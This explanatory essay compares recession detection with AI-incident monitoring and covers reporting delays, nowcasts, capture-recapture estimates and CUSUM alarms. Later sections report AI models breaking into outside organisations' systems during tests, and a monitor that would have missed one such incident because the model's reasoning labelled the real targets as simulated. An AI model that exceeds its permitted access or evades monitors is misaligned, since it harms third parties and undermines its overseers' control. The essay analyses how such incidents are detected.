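Such a false alarm can happen partly because unemployment often rises when economic growth merely slows, whereas the committee requires activity to fall before it declares a recession. Unemployment rose from 4.4% to 5.0% in the seven months before the December 2007 peak. That early rise helped the rule detect the 2008 recession quickly, but unemployment can rise in the same way during a slowdown that never becomes a recession.

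### Markov-switching models

A Markov-switching model gives a probability that the economy is in recession, rather than a yes or no like the Sahm rule. It assumes that the economy is always in one of two hidden states, expansion or recession, and that each state tends to persist.

The economist James Hamilton publishes a version that uses only GDP growth, which he describes in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*. In its current settings, GDP grows at an annual rate of 3.9% in an average expansion quarter and shrinks at 1.5% in an average recession quarter, and individual quarters scatter around both averages with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. An expansion has a 94.4% chance of continuing into the next quarter and a recession a 69.6% chance. If $q$ is the probability of recession before the new growth figure $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

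$$P(\text{recession} \mid x) = \frac{q\, f_R(x)}{q\, f_R(x) + (1-q)\, f_E(x)}$$

where $f_R(x)$ and $f_E(x)$ measure how likely that figure is in a recession and in an expansion.

Suppose the economy was certainly expanding last quarter, so $q$ is 5.6%, and GDP then shrinks at a rate of 1.5%. That is about four times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, but because recessions seldom start in any given quarter, the probability of a recession rises to only 20%. A second quarter like it raises the probability to 48%, and a third to 70%. A single quarter of −6% would have raised it to 73%. The model therefore takes most of a year to detect a mild recession, though it detects a collapse quickly.

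Hamilton calculates the probability that the economy was in recession in the previous quarter, using the newest figure as a check. He declares a recession when that probability passes 67%. The declaration stands until the probability drops below 33%, which keeps it from switching on and off repeatedly. In the example, he would declare a recession after the third figure, about ten months after the recession began.

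Users of monthly versions similarly wait until the probability has stayed high for several months. A fall in one month's figures may be caused by a strike or a storm, or may disappear when the data are revised, so it is unlikely to keep the probability high for long. One quarter of GDP is also weak evidence. In *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* (2005), Marcelle Chauvet and Hamilton found that GDP had grown in 19 of the 45 post-war recession quarters they studied. They also found that waiting for one more quarter of GDP, or one more month of monthly indicators, reduced the risk of misclassification.

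This caution uses up most of the time the model was supposed to save. Hamilton's rule would have identified the start of a recession before the committee did in only two of the six cases since 1978. One of those two calls would have come in November 1979, before the date the committee gives for the economy's peak. In the other four cases, the rule was one to three months behind the committee. It did better with the ends of recessions, where it was ahead of the committee in four of six cases, and by 11 months for the 2001 recession. The calls before 2005 are reconstructed from old vintages of the data, and Hamilton has made the later ones in real time.

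The 2008 recession was hard for every method to detect. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) describes their results, drawing on a review by Hamilton. A monthly Markov-switching model by Chauvet and Jeremy Piger and the GDP version both signalled the recession in January 2009, a year after it began and a month after the committee announced it. A model based on the gap between long and short interest rates had given a 50% probability of recession in April 2007, but by 20 August 2008, in the eighth month of the recession, it gave 0.1%.

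### The index of leading indicators

The US Commerce Department used to publish an index that combined series thought to move ahead of the economy, such as orders for new investment, housing permits and stock prices. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, plots the index as it stood in November 1995. That version falls before every recession from the late 1940s onwards.

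In the September 1974 vintage, the index was still climbing, although a recession had begun ten months earlier. Nothing in that vintage or the ones before it would have led a reader to expect a downturn. After this failure, the Commerce Department changed how it built the index. In the December 1989 vintage, the values for the same months of 1973 and 1974 predict the recession well.

Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, ran the first proper real-time test of the composite leading index. They found that its forecasts of industrial production were substantially worse when made using only the data available at the time. A companion chapter, *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index*, describes the data set they built, which has more than 70,000 entries and covers every version of the index published since 1968. The component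 data had changed between versions. Once the index's compilers knew when the recessions had happened, they had also updated the weights and added or dropped components to improve its performance.

The Conference Board, a business research group, took over the index in the mid-1990s, and two of its economists disputed this account. In *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) argue that the compilers changed components mostly because a series had ended, got worse or been replaced by a better one. They also found that the index improved real-time forecasts of growth in a broader measure of current activity, even though its components changed. But they acknowledge that the 1996 overhaul removed two false signals from the index's history, and that they can't rule out some fitting to past data.

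Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found that the index helped to forecast industrial production in real time, contrary to Diebold and Rudebusch's finding, but that a simple extrapolation did about as well as the index for the broader measure. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators*, the later version of their paper, adds that the benefit for industrial production is no longer significant if the test mixes real-time values of the index with revised production data, so mixing data vintages can make a detector look worse than it is.

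So the index may have been of some use, but much less than the 1995 chart suggests. A detector judged on revised data usually looks better than it is, because its inputs include corrections that nobody had at the time. If its designers also adjusted it after seeing the outcomes, the test partly measures their hindsight. Testing with only the data available at the time fixes the first problem but not necessarily the second. The Sahm rule uses a series that is rarely revised by much, but it still gave a false alarm in a later episode that hadn't been used to set its threshold.

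Testing enough rules for detecting recessions makes it easy to find one with a perfect record. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) combined 4,356 indicators with 2,500 thresholds and found 137,457 combinations that reproduce past recessions without error. These combinations can't all be equally good at detecting the next recession, and the past record gives no way to choose among them.

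To limit hindsight, Michaillat's algorithm takes unemployment and vacancy data only up to some date, finds the rules that fit them perfectly, and scores different ways of choosing among those rules on the next episode. Choosing the rules whose first warnings had come earliest in the past worked worst. Over the six recessions since 1978, the resulting algorithm gave its first warning an average of 1.2 months after the start and reached 100% certainty after 4.8 months. The committee's announcements took 6.3 months, counted from the first month of recession. The algorithm also took the 2023–2024 slowdown for a recession, reaching 100% certainty in July 2024. Michaillat acknowledges that he designed it knowing how all these episodes had turned out, so the test can't remove hindsight completely.

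### Combining indicators that arrive on different dates

The methods described so far mostly require waiting for one or two data series. Nowcasting models use many series and update their estimate of current growth whenever a new figure comes out. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) lists the New York Fed's Staff Nowcast, the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow and a euro-area model at the European Central Bank among the best known.

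The practical difficulty is that the newest data are incomplete. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025), which nowcasts growth in the euro area, uses 57 monthly series, three weekly and four daily. Share prices for this month are already known, while some monthly series lag by as much as three months. If an analyst lines up the series by date, they end at different points, which economists call a ragged edge. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), on nowcasting Singapore's GDP, describes the usual remedy, a dynamic factor model:

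$$x_{i,t} = \lambda_i f_t + e_{i,t}$$

Each indicator $x_i$ reflects a common factor $f$, roughly the state of the economy, with its own strength $\lambda_i$ and error $e_i$. A procedure called the Kalman filter estimates $f$ from whichever indicators are available. When a new figure arrives, the filter moves the estimate by a fraction of the difference between that figure and the model's prediction. If the current estimate has variance $V$ and the new figure has error variance $R$, that fraction is $V/(V+R)$.

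Suppose the model expects growth of 2%, with a variance of 1. A business survey, available immediately, points to 0%, with an error variance of 4. The nowcast moves 1/5 of the way towards the survey figure, to 1.6%, and its variance falls to 0.8. A month later, production data with an error variance of 1 point to 0.5%. The nowcast moves 0.8/1.8 of the way towards that figure, to 1.1%, and its variance falls to 0.44. Without the survey, the variance would now be 0.5. The survey therefore reduced the variance by a fifth when it was the only new data, but by only a ninth once the production data were available.

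Early, noisy indicators are therefore valuable mainly because they are early. A test on complete data will undervalue them and overvalue the slow ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) gives the example of industrial production, which may matter a lot to an estimate in the final vintage but contributes nothing to one made before its release. The calculation above also assumes that the errors are unrelated, but ten surveys of managers who have all read the same alarming headlines contain much less information than ten independent surveys.

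The NBER's committee normally gives little weight to weekly claims for unemployment benefits, an early indicator, because the monthly employment surveys are more reliable. But those surveys cover the period around the 12th of the month, and in March 2020 the economic collapse at the start of the pandemic came after that. Claims rose to unprecedented levels in the weeks ending 21 and 28 March, so the committee used them as evidence that activity had dropped sharply within the month.

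### How far the comparison with AI harm goes

Someone monitoring an AI system for harm also has to spot a hidden change in data that arrive late, but most of the methods above depend on things that AI harms mostly lack.

Recessions have an agreed definition and a committee that applies it, which is how we know the Sahm rule was wrong when it signalled a recession in 2024. If a developer's alarm for dangerous medical advice goes off and complaints then fall, no committee will decide a year later whether the advice had become more dangerous, so the developer will struggle to learn how often its alarm is wrong or how late it goes off.

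Economists can also test a rule against 15 US recessions since 1929, though even that is a small sample. When Michaillat added data from 2022 to 2025, about a third of the previously perfect rules were no longer perfect. Few kinds of AI harm have anything like 15 well-documented cases with known onsets. AI systems also change, so a threshold that suited one version of a chatbot may not suit the next, just as the American threshold did not suit Japan.

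Economic statistics come out on a fixed schedule, so a missing figure is obvious, as with the blank for October 2025 in FRED's Sahm rule series. Complaints about a chatbot have no due date, so a low monthly count may mean either that there were few problems or that some complaints have yet to arrive.

A recession exists only in the totals, so no single dismissal or closed shop proves that one has begun. AI harm can be easier to recognise in this respect, because a single incident may be enough to prove it. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by reading the records of its agent's runs, without needing a statistical threshold or a probability estimate. Statistical detection matters most for harms whose individual cases look ordinary, such as wrong answers about drug doses, where only a rise in their number would show that something had changed.

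## Why the count of AI incidents for a past month keeps changing

Anyone monitoring AI incidents has to compare recent months with earlier ones to notice a rise. Late reports make the recent counts too low. The counts for older months also change, sometimes years later, when somebody searches the old records again or learns that an event happened in a different month. Statisticians can often correct for late reports because they tend to follow a pattern, but the results of a new search are much harder to predict.

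### The reporting triangle

Epidemiologists have dealt with late reports for decades. During the AIDS epidemic, a case could take months or years to reach the health authorities, so the epidemic could appear to be slowing in the newest figures when it wasn't. The usual remedy starts with a reporting triangle, a table that sorts events by the month they happened and how long they took to be recorded.

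Suppose that a chatbot's developer draws up such a table of complaints about dangerous advice at the end of April, and that every complaint arrives within three months of the month in which the chatbot gave the advice.

| Month of the advice | Arrived the same month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later | Total so far | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
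| February | 30 | 18 | 9 | – | 57 | 60 |
| March | 15 | 9 | – | – | 24 | 30 |
| April | 24 | – | – | – | 24 | 48 |

The dashes stand for complaints that have yet to arrive. To estimate them, the developer works out how much a month's count normally grows. The counts for January, February and March, each taken at the end of its own month, added up to 65. One month later they added up to 104, a factor of 1.6. Over the next month, the combined count for January and February grew from 80 to 95, a factor of 1.19. Over the month after that, January's count grew from 38 to 40, a factor of 1.05. Multiplying the three factors gives 2, so about half of a month's complaints have arrived by the end of that month. By the same method, 80% have arrived one month later and 95% two months later.

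The nowcast divides the count so far by the share that normally arrives by that age:

$$\hat N_t = \frac{n_t(a)}{F(a)}$$

$n_t(a)$ is the count for month $t$ at age $a$, and $F(a)$ is the share of all eventual reports that normally arrive by that age. March and April both have 24 complaints so far, but dividing by $F(a)$ gives a nowcast of 24/0.8 = 30 for March and 24/0.5 = 48 for April. The advice probably got worse, or more people used the chatbot, although the raw totals don't show a rise. Economists would call revisions to the raw count partly noise, because anyone who knows the usual delays can predict them. Revisions to a good nowcast should be what they call news, which can't be predicted from the information available when the nowcast was made.

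Of the 145 complaints in the table, 89 (61%) arrived in the same month. This share is too high because the latest months can so far include only complaints that arrived quickly, so using it would give a nowcast for April of only 39, which is too low. The growth factors avoid this error by comparing counts only for months that have reached both ages.

### How late the reports of self-driving car incidents arrive

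*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of correction to AI. It draws on public health surveillance and cites a 1994 review of that field by Silvia Declich and Anne Carter. Its data come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on news coverage. For July 2014 to February 2025, the database held 565 reports on 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, and the mean delay between incident and report was 170 days.

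Instead of reading the shares off a triangle, they fitted a smooth curve to the delays. They chose a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. The fitted bell curve has a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59, with delays measured in days, so the share of reports that have arrived after $a$ days is

$$F(a) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln a - 2.84}{2.59}\right)$$

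where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The median delay is $e^{2.84}$, or about 17 days. At 30 days, $\ln a$ is 3.40, which is 0.22 standard deviations above the mean, and 59% of a bell curve lies below that point.

| Time since the incident | Share of reports that have arrived |
|---|---|
| 17 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 59% |
| 90 days | 74% |
| 180 days | 82% |
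| 1 year | 88% |
| 3.3 years | 95% |

If the database holds six incidents that happened exactly 30 days ago, the nowcast is 6/0.59, or about 10. On the last day of a month, though, that month's incidents are anywhere from 0 to 30 days old, and on average only about 44% of their reports have arrived, so six recorded incidents from that month would suggest about 14.

Even with the right age, the estimate of 10 is rough. It implies about four missing incidents, with a standard error of nearly three. The real counts are also smaller. The database never recorded more than four autonomous vehicle incidents in a month, and it recorded none in 57% of months. When the count is zero, the formula's estimate is also zero, however recent the month. A better method would add the number of late reports expected from the long-run average. At an average of 0.6 incidents a month, with 41% of reports arriving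 after 30 days, roughly one in five months with no incidents recorded by day 30 would later gain one.

Abraham and colleagues then made a correction that doesn't match their fitted curve. They adjusted only the latest six months of vehicle data because, they said, 95% of delays are shorter than that. According to their curve, 18% of reports take longer than six months, and it takes 3.3 years for 95% to arrive. They discarded delays of more than five years as invalid, but even if we cut the curve off at five years, it takes about 20 months for 95% of reports to arrive. If the curve is right, a month with 10 incidents recorded seven months later should be corrected to about 12, but their pipeline leaves it at 10.

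The curve may be wrong instead. It implies a mean delay of 490 days, or about 110 excluding delays of more than five years, and neither is close to the recorded 170. Or the six-month window may be based only on recent incidents, as the deepfake window was. In any case, the count for a month that has just left the window is less certain than it looks.

A monitor needs to know how long the first report of an incident takes to appear, but the curve may also include the delays of later reports. Abraham and colleagues calculated each delay as the report date minus the incident date, and they don't describe keeping only the first report of each incident. Their 565 reports cover 75 incidents, an average of more than seven each, so many may be follow-ups. Suppose a newspaper covers a crash one day after it happens, then writes about the investigation after 30 days, the lawsuit after 200 and the settlement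 after 400. The mean delay of the four articles is 158 days, even though the first appeared after one day.

If the data include follow-up reports, the curve overstates the time to the first report and the nowcast is too high. For example, if 90% of first reports arrive within 30 days, the estimated total from six recorded incidents should be about seven, not 10. Using an article's publication date as the report date causes the opposite error, because someone who relies on the database also has to wait for its editors to add the incident.

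### The comparison with California's collision records

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report any collision within ten days, so its records can be used to check the news-based counts. Abraham and colleagues compared the two sources month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give this period as 85 months, but the dates span 74.) The database listed zero to four incidents a month, while the state's Department of Motor Vehicles received reports of up to 22 collisions a month.

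The correlation between the news series and the official records was only 0.123. If late reporting were the main reason for the weak correlation, shifting one series by a few months should have improved the match. The best shift, with the news two months behind the official records, raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

They also sorted every month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once for each source. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

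$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. So the phase according to the news was almost no help in predicting the phase according to the official record.

Sometimes the sources showed opposite trends. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. The news-based measure of risk rose slightly over the same period because the suspension attracted so much coverage.

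The two sources count different things, though. The database includes events outside California and some that weren't collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software. Counts between zero and four also vary by chance, which would weaken the correlation even if journalists covered a random sample of collisions. The comparison still shows that correcting a news-based count for late reports won't make it a good measure of how often these cars crash, but we can't use it to estimate what share of serious collisions the press missed.

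Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should judge which phase a type of incident has reached, using the counts as one input. They read the reports and picked out Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew how important these events had turned out to be, which a panel meeting at the time would not have known.

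### The change in deepfakes that dates to March 2022

The same database held 1,114 reports of 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. For incidents before 2019, the delays were often several years. Since 2021 the median has been one day and the mean 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents entered the record within four months. Some of this improvement may come from the same error as the 61% in the triangle example, because by the autumn of 2025 late reports of a 2017 incident had had eight years to arrive, while those of an incident from that summer had had only a few months.

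Abraham and colleagues corrected the last four months of the deepfake series, multiplying the newest month's count by up to five. With a median delay of one day, that count should rarely need to be more than doubled, even on the last day of the month. A larger correction would make sense only if editors were slow to add incidents or recent delays were longer than the median suggests.

Abraham and colleagues then tried to separate a change in harm from changes in publicity and in the availability of deepfake software. They measured publicity by Google searches for "deepfake", and availability by the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. Using an algorithm that detects lasting shifts, they found that in March 2022 incidents rose above the level these factors predicted and stayed there for the remaining 43 months.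 The raw counts stayed low until 2023, which they take as evidence that the adjusted series shows the change about a year earlier.

However, the algorithm had data up to September 2025. An analyst in March 2022 would have had one month of data after the change instead of 43, and a single month above the expected level looks like chance. The expected level would also have been different, because the model's time trend was estimated from the later years.

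There were also very few incidents to analyze. The database recorded about 0.3 a month from July 2020 to February 2022. When Abraham and colleagues divided the series more finely, they found about 0.7 a month from October 2021 to December 2022. Over the last ten months of 2022, the higher rate would have produced seven incidents and the lower rate three. After the first several of those months, the totals would have differed by one or two.

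The date of the rise also depends on the settings. The finer division puts the changes in October 2021 and January 2023. The main change falls in February 2022 or September 2021, depending on how quickly the model discounts old GitHub stars. The September date comes from a 24-month half-life, which gave March 2022 in the main analysis. The rise appears with every setting, so it may well be real. But the analysis dates it in hindsight, and someone watching the database would probably not have recognised it before 2023, when the raw counts rose.

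### How Anthropic's count went from three to four

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the incident that also led it to discover the Medicare breach. Two days later Anthropic began searching records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in 141,006 test runs, the company found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. It found all three on 24 July.

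In August, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, along with the results of a much wider search. The first pass checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

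Anthropic has given no exact day for any of the four, so their lags are ranges.

| Model involved | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Days until found | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 182–242 | 9 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | 24 July 2026 | at most 114 | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | 24 July 2026 | at most 114 | 30 July |
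| Internal research model | June 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 24–53 | 30 July |

The June date comes from a letter to Anthropic by Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, so it must have involved either Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to find it. On 2 September, Casar also asked in the letter whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic had already found the fourth by then, but didn't tell the public until a week later.

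Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the first three incidents. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. As in the Medicare case, the developer's own records already contained the evidence.

A nowcast would not have helped here, because the count on 22 July was zero for every month, and dividing zero by any share still gives zero. The nowcast formula also assumes that the chance of a report depends on the incident's age. For these incidents it depended on when somebody searched, which is why incidents from April and June were found on the same day. The January incident, the oldest of the four, was found last because the first search had left out its transcript.

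The total also depends on what one counts. Anthropic's four incidents occurred across seven test runs, because four runs of one test involved attacks on the same organisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August after its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic did not include it in the four, and the model in that case had internet access by design. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts the first three incidents into a single entry, while the AI Incident Database gives each its own. Depending on the source and the definition, the count could correctly be one, three, four, five or seven.

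The dates in a public database can also be misleading. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) dates the Mythos 5 incident to 30 July. Anthropic hadn't said when it happened, so the editor used the date of the first public disclosure. The recorded delay is therefore zero, although Anthropic had known about the incident for six days by then and it may have happened in April. The database lists the January incident under September. Someone counting by month would find three incidents in July and one in September, but at least one belongs to January, one to April and one to June.

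If editors often date incidents this way, the database will make reporting seem faster than it is. The practice could partly explain the one-day median for deepfakes, because it is often hard to know when someone made or first used one. The same entry also shows the problem with follow-ups. It has 16 reports, including Anthropic's assessment of 9 September, so an analyst who used every report would record delays of both 0 and 41 days for one incident.

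### Estimating what two searches both missed

When two searches cover the same records, the overlap between their results gives some idea of how much both of them missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many patients are missing from two overlapping registers. If the first search finds $n_1$ incidents, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ incidents appear in both, the estimated total is

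$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one search finds 20 incidents and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second search found 10 of the first search's 20 incidents, so it seems to catch about half. If its 15 incidents are half of the total, the total is 30. Together the two searches found 25 different incidents, which leaves about five that neither found.

For Anthropic, the earlier searches had found four incidents, and the wide search found the same four. The formula gives a total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which implies that none are missing. But four is a very small sample, and a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four known ones one time in 16.

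A larger problem is that the formula assumes the searches are independent, meaning that the second search is as likely to find an incident the first missed as one the first found. This is rarely true, because some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 40 incidents, and each search catches 90% of the 20 obvious ones but only 10% of the 20 subtle ones. Each search then finds about 20 incidents, and about 16.4 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of 24.4, which is only about one more than the 23.6 the searches found between them, although they actually missed about 16.

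Anthropic's two searches had features in common that could make them miss the same incidents. Both used AI to review the transcripts, and Anthropic designed the wide search after it knew about the four incidents. Anthropic also tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the known incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to classify the systems it was attacking as simulated. Two searches that relied on such monitors would both miss incidents of this kind, even though their results could overlap perfectly.

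Dependence can also make the estimate too high. The August search covered transcripts that the July search had left out, so the two could not have found any of the same incidents. With an overlap of zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The overlap is zero because the searches covered different records, so it is not evidence of how many incidents remain.

The best complement to a search of transcripts would be a search of different evidence, such as network logs or the affected organisations' records. METR's investigation may come closer to this because METR has wide access to transcripts and staff, but the investigation also depends on what Anthropic recorded. Outside reports would not have helped here, because the organisations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing.

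For now, the main reason to think few severe incidents remain is that the wide search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first. That is decent evidence about incidents that leave a web address or something similar in a transcript, but much weaker evidence about any that don't. Anthropic's statement also leaves open how many milder incidents there were.

### When people start reporting sooner

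A nowcast uses past delays to correct present counts, so it goes wrong when the delays change. The developer in the earlier example normally receives half of the complaints about a month's advice by the end of that month. If every month's advice leads to 40 complaints, 20 normally arrive by then. If a newspaper story about the chatbot makes people complain sooner, so that 32 of the 40 arrive by then, the nowcast becomes 32/0.5 = 64. The developer sees a 60% rise in harm, although harm hasn't changed. If complaints slow down instead, for example because the developer has hidden the complaint form deep in a menu, the nowcast can miss a real rise.

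The next month's complaints help tell the two explanations apart. If harm has risen to 64, about 19 more complaints should arrive that month. If people are only complaining sooner, at most eight are still to come. The developer can correct the mistake only by waiting a month, which lengthens the detection delay.

Publicity can also prompt complaints from people who would otherwise never have complained. Both the early and the late columns of the triangle then grow, as they would if the chatbot had become more dangerous, and waiting doesn't help distinguish the two. Abraham and colleagues found a possible sign of this in the deepfake data. A rise of one standard deviation in Google searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, after allowing for how much software was available. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.12), but an effect half as large would still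 cause false alarms.

Reporting can speed up abruptly, as it did with the three Anthropic incidents discovered in July. They had gone unnoticed for weeks or months, then came to light three days after another company's disclosure. A count by date of discovery would show a sudden cluster in late July, though the incidents happened at different times.

A new reporting law could make people report sooner and also add events that nobody would have reported before. Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines of between 24 hours and 15 days, depending on severity. Strict deadlines would remove most of the need for a nowcast if companies met them. Until then, the delays from before the law would be a poor guide, and the monitor would need to start a new reporting triangle. Filling it would take at least as long as the slowest reports take to arrive. Using only the latest few months would avoid the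 wait, but the shares would then be based on very few events. Abraham and colleagues list delay models that can change over time as future work.

### Events that nobody reports

A nowcast leaves out events that nobody ever reports, and the triangle can't reveal how many there are. If the reporting share is $r$, the full estimate is

$$\hat N_t = \frac{n_t(a)}{r \, F(a)}$$

If the nowcast for April is 48 complaints and one in ten cases is reported, there were about 480 cases of dangerous advice. Estimating the reporting share $r$ requires evidence from outside the complaints, such as a survey of users or a random sample of conversations.

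*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that public databases capture only a fraction of AI harms. Databases that draw on the news overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent harms that build up slowly or affect many people a little.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing two periods instead of estimating the true number in either. If a database captures 5% of cases in both years, the missing 95% doesn't affect the percentage change. They also estimate exposure separately, so that wider use of a system doesn't look like greater danger. They suggest giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

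The comparison works only if the reporting share stays about the same, and their own example shows how much it can change. They looked for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individual people, so most of that total must come from entries that each cover many people. One of these draws on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users were affected. No 2024 entry covered many people, so most of the apparent increase may reflect what companies and other organisations chose to publish. We therefore can't use the two totals to work out how much more often chatbots gave such responses in 2025.

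## How much evidence an alarm needs and how long that takes

Even a complete count of harm varies by chance. A developer that averages 10 reports of harm a week will receive 14 or more about one week in seven, even if nothing has changed. If the system then becomes 20% more dangerous, the developer will still receive 10 reports or fewer in about a third of weeks. An alarm that goes off at the first bad week will therefore often be wrong, but more people get hurt if the developer waits for near certainty.

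Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection. A rate shifts at an unknown date, and the monitor tries to detect the shift as soon as possible while keeping false alarms to a given rate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th reading, a change too small to see on a chart. With an alarm threshold of 2, the standard method detected the rise 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it gave a false alarm at reading 112.

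### The CUSUM algorithm for counts

That standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It needs two rates, the normal one ($\lambda_0$) and the raised one that the monitor wants to catch ($\lambda_1$). For weekly counts it works as follows:

1. Start the sum $S$ at zero and choose a threshold $h$.
2. When the week's count $x$ arrives, calculate the increment $\ell = x \ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0) - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$.
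3. Add the increment to the sum. If the result is below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if the sum has reached $h$. Otherwise wait for the next week.

The increment is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the week's count at the raised rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. If reports arrive independently, so that weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the increment for detecting a doubling from 10 reports a week to 20 is $0.693x - 10$, where $x$ is the week's count. A count of 15 or more therefore raises the sum, and any smaller count lowers it.

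In the example below, the rate doubles at the start of week 4 and the threshold is 6.25.

| Week | Reports | Increment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | +1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 11 | −2.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | +2.48 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 17 | +1.78 | 4.26 |
| 6 | 21 | +4.56 | 8.82 (alarm) |

None of the last three counts would have set off the alarm alone, since that takes 24 reports in one week. An older method, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest count, so at the same threshold it would not have set off an alarm for any of the three.

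The reset at zero keeps quiet weeks from delaying a later alarm. At the normal rate, the sum falls by about 3 points a week on average. Without the reset, ten normal weeks would take it to about −31, and it would then take eight weeks at the doubled rate to get back to zero.

### The delay formula

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detection rule by its average delay in the worst case, when both the date of the change and the data before it are the least favourable. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the sum is at zero. Lorden's theory was the first of its kind, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. He proved that, to a first approximation, no rule can do better than CUSUM as false alarms become rarer. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at every false alarm rate, as *Asymptotically Optimal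 Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) notes. Both results assume that the monitor knows the rates before and after the change and that the observations are independent.

The best achievable delay is roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}, \qquad I = \lambda_1 \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$$

where $\gamma$ is the mean time between false alarms and $I$ is the average increment per week once the rate has risen. Statisticians call $I$ the Kullback–Leibler information. The sum has to climb to about $\ln \gamma$, and it climbs by $I$ a week.

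Suppose the developer will accept one false alarm in ten years, or 520 weeks. The natural logarithm of 520 is 6.25, the threshold used in the example. A doubling from 10 reports a week gives 3.86 units of information a week, so detection takes about 1.6 weeks. A rise of 20% gives only 0.19 units a week, so detection takes about 33 weeks.

These figures assume that every harmful event leads to a report. If one in ten events is reported, the developer sees one report a week instead of ten and gets a tenth of the information each week. The table also gives the extra harm, which is the number of events above the normal rate before the alarm.

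| Events reported | Rise in harm | Delay by the formula | Extra harm before the alarm | Closer estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Doubling | 1.6 weeks | 16 events | 2 weeks |
| All | 20% | 33 weeks | 67 events | 19 weeks |
| One in ten | Doubling | 16 weeks | 162 events | 11 weeks |
| One in ten | 20% | 333 weeks (6.4 years) | 666 events | 86 weeks |

If one small rise in the rate of harm is half as large as another, it takes about four times as long to detect, because the evidence gathered in a given time is proportional to the square of the rise. The smaller rise therefore causes about twice as much extra harm before anyone notices it.

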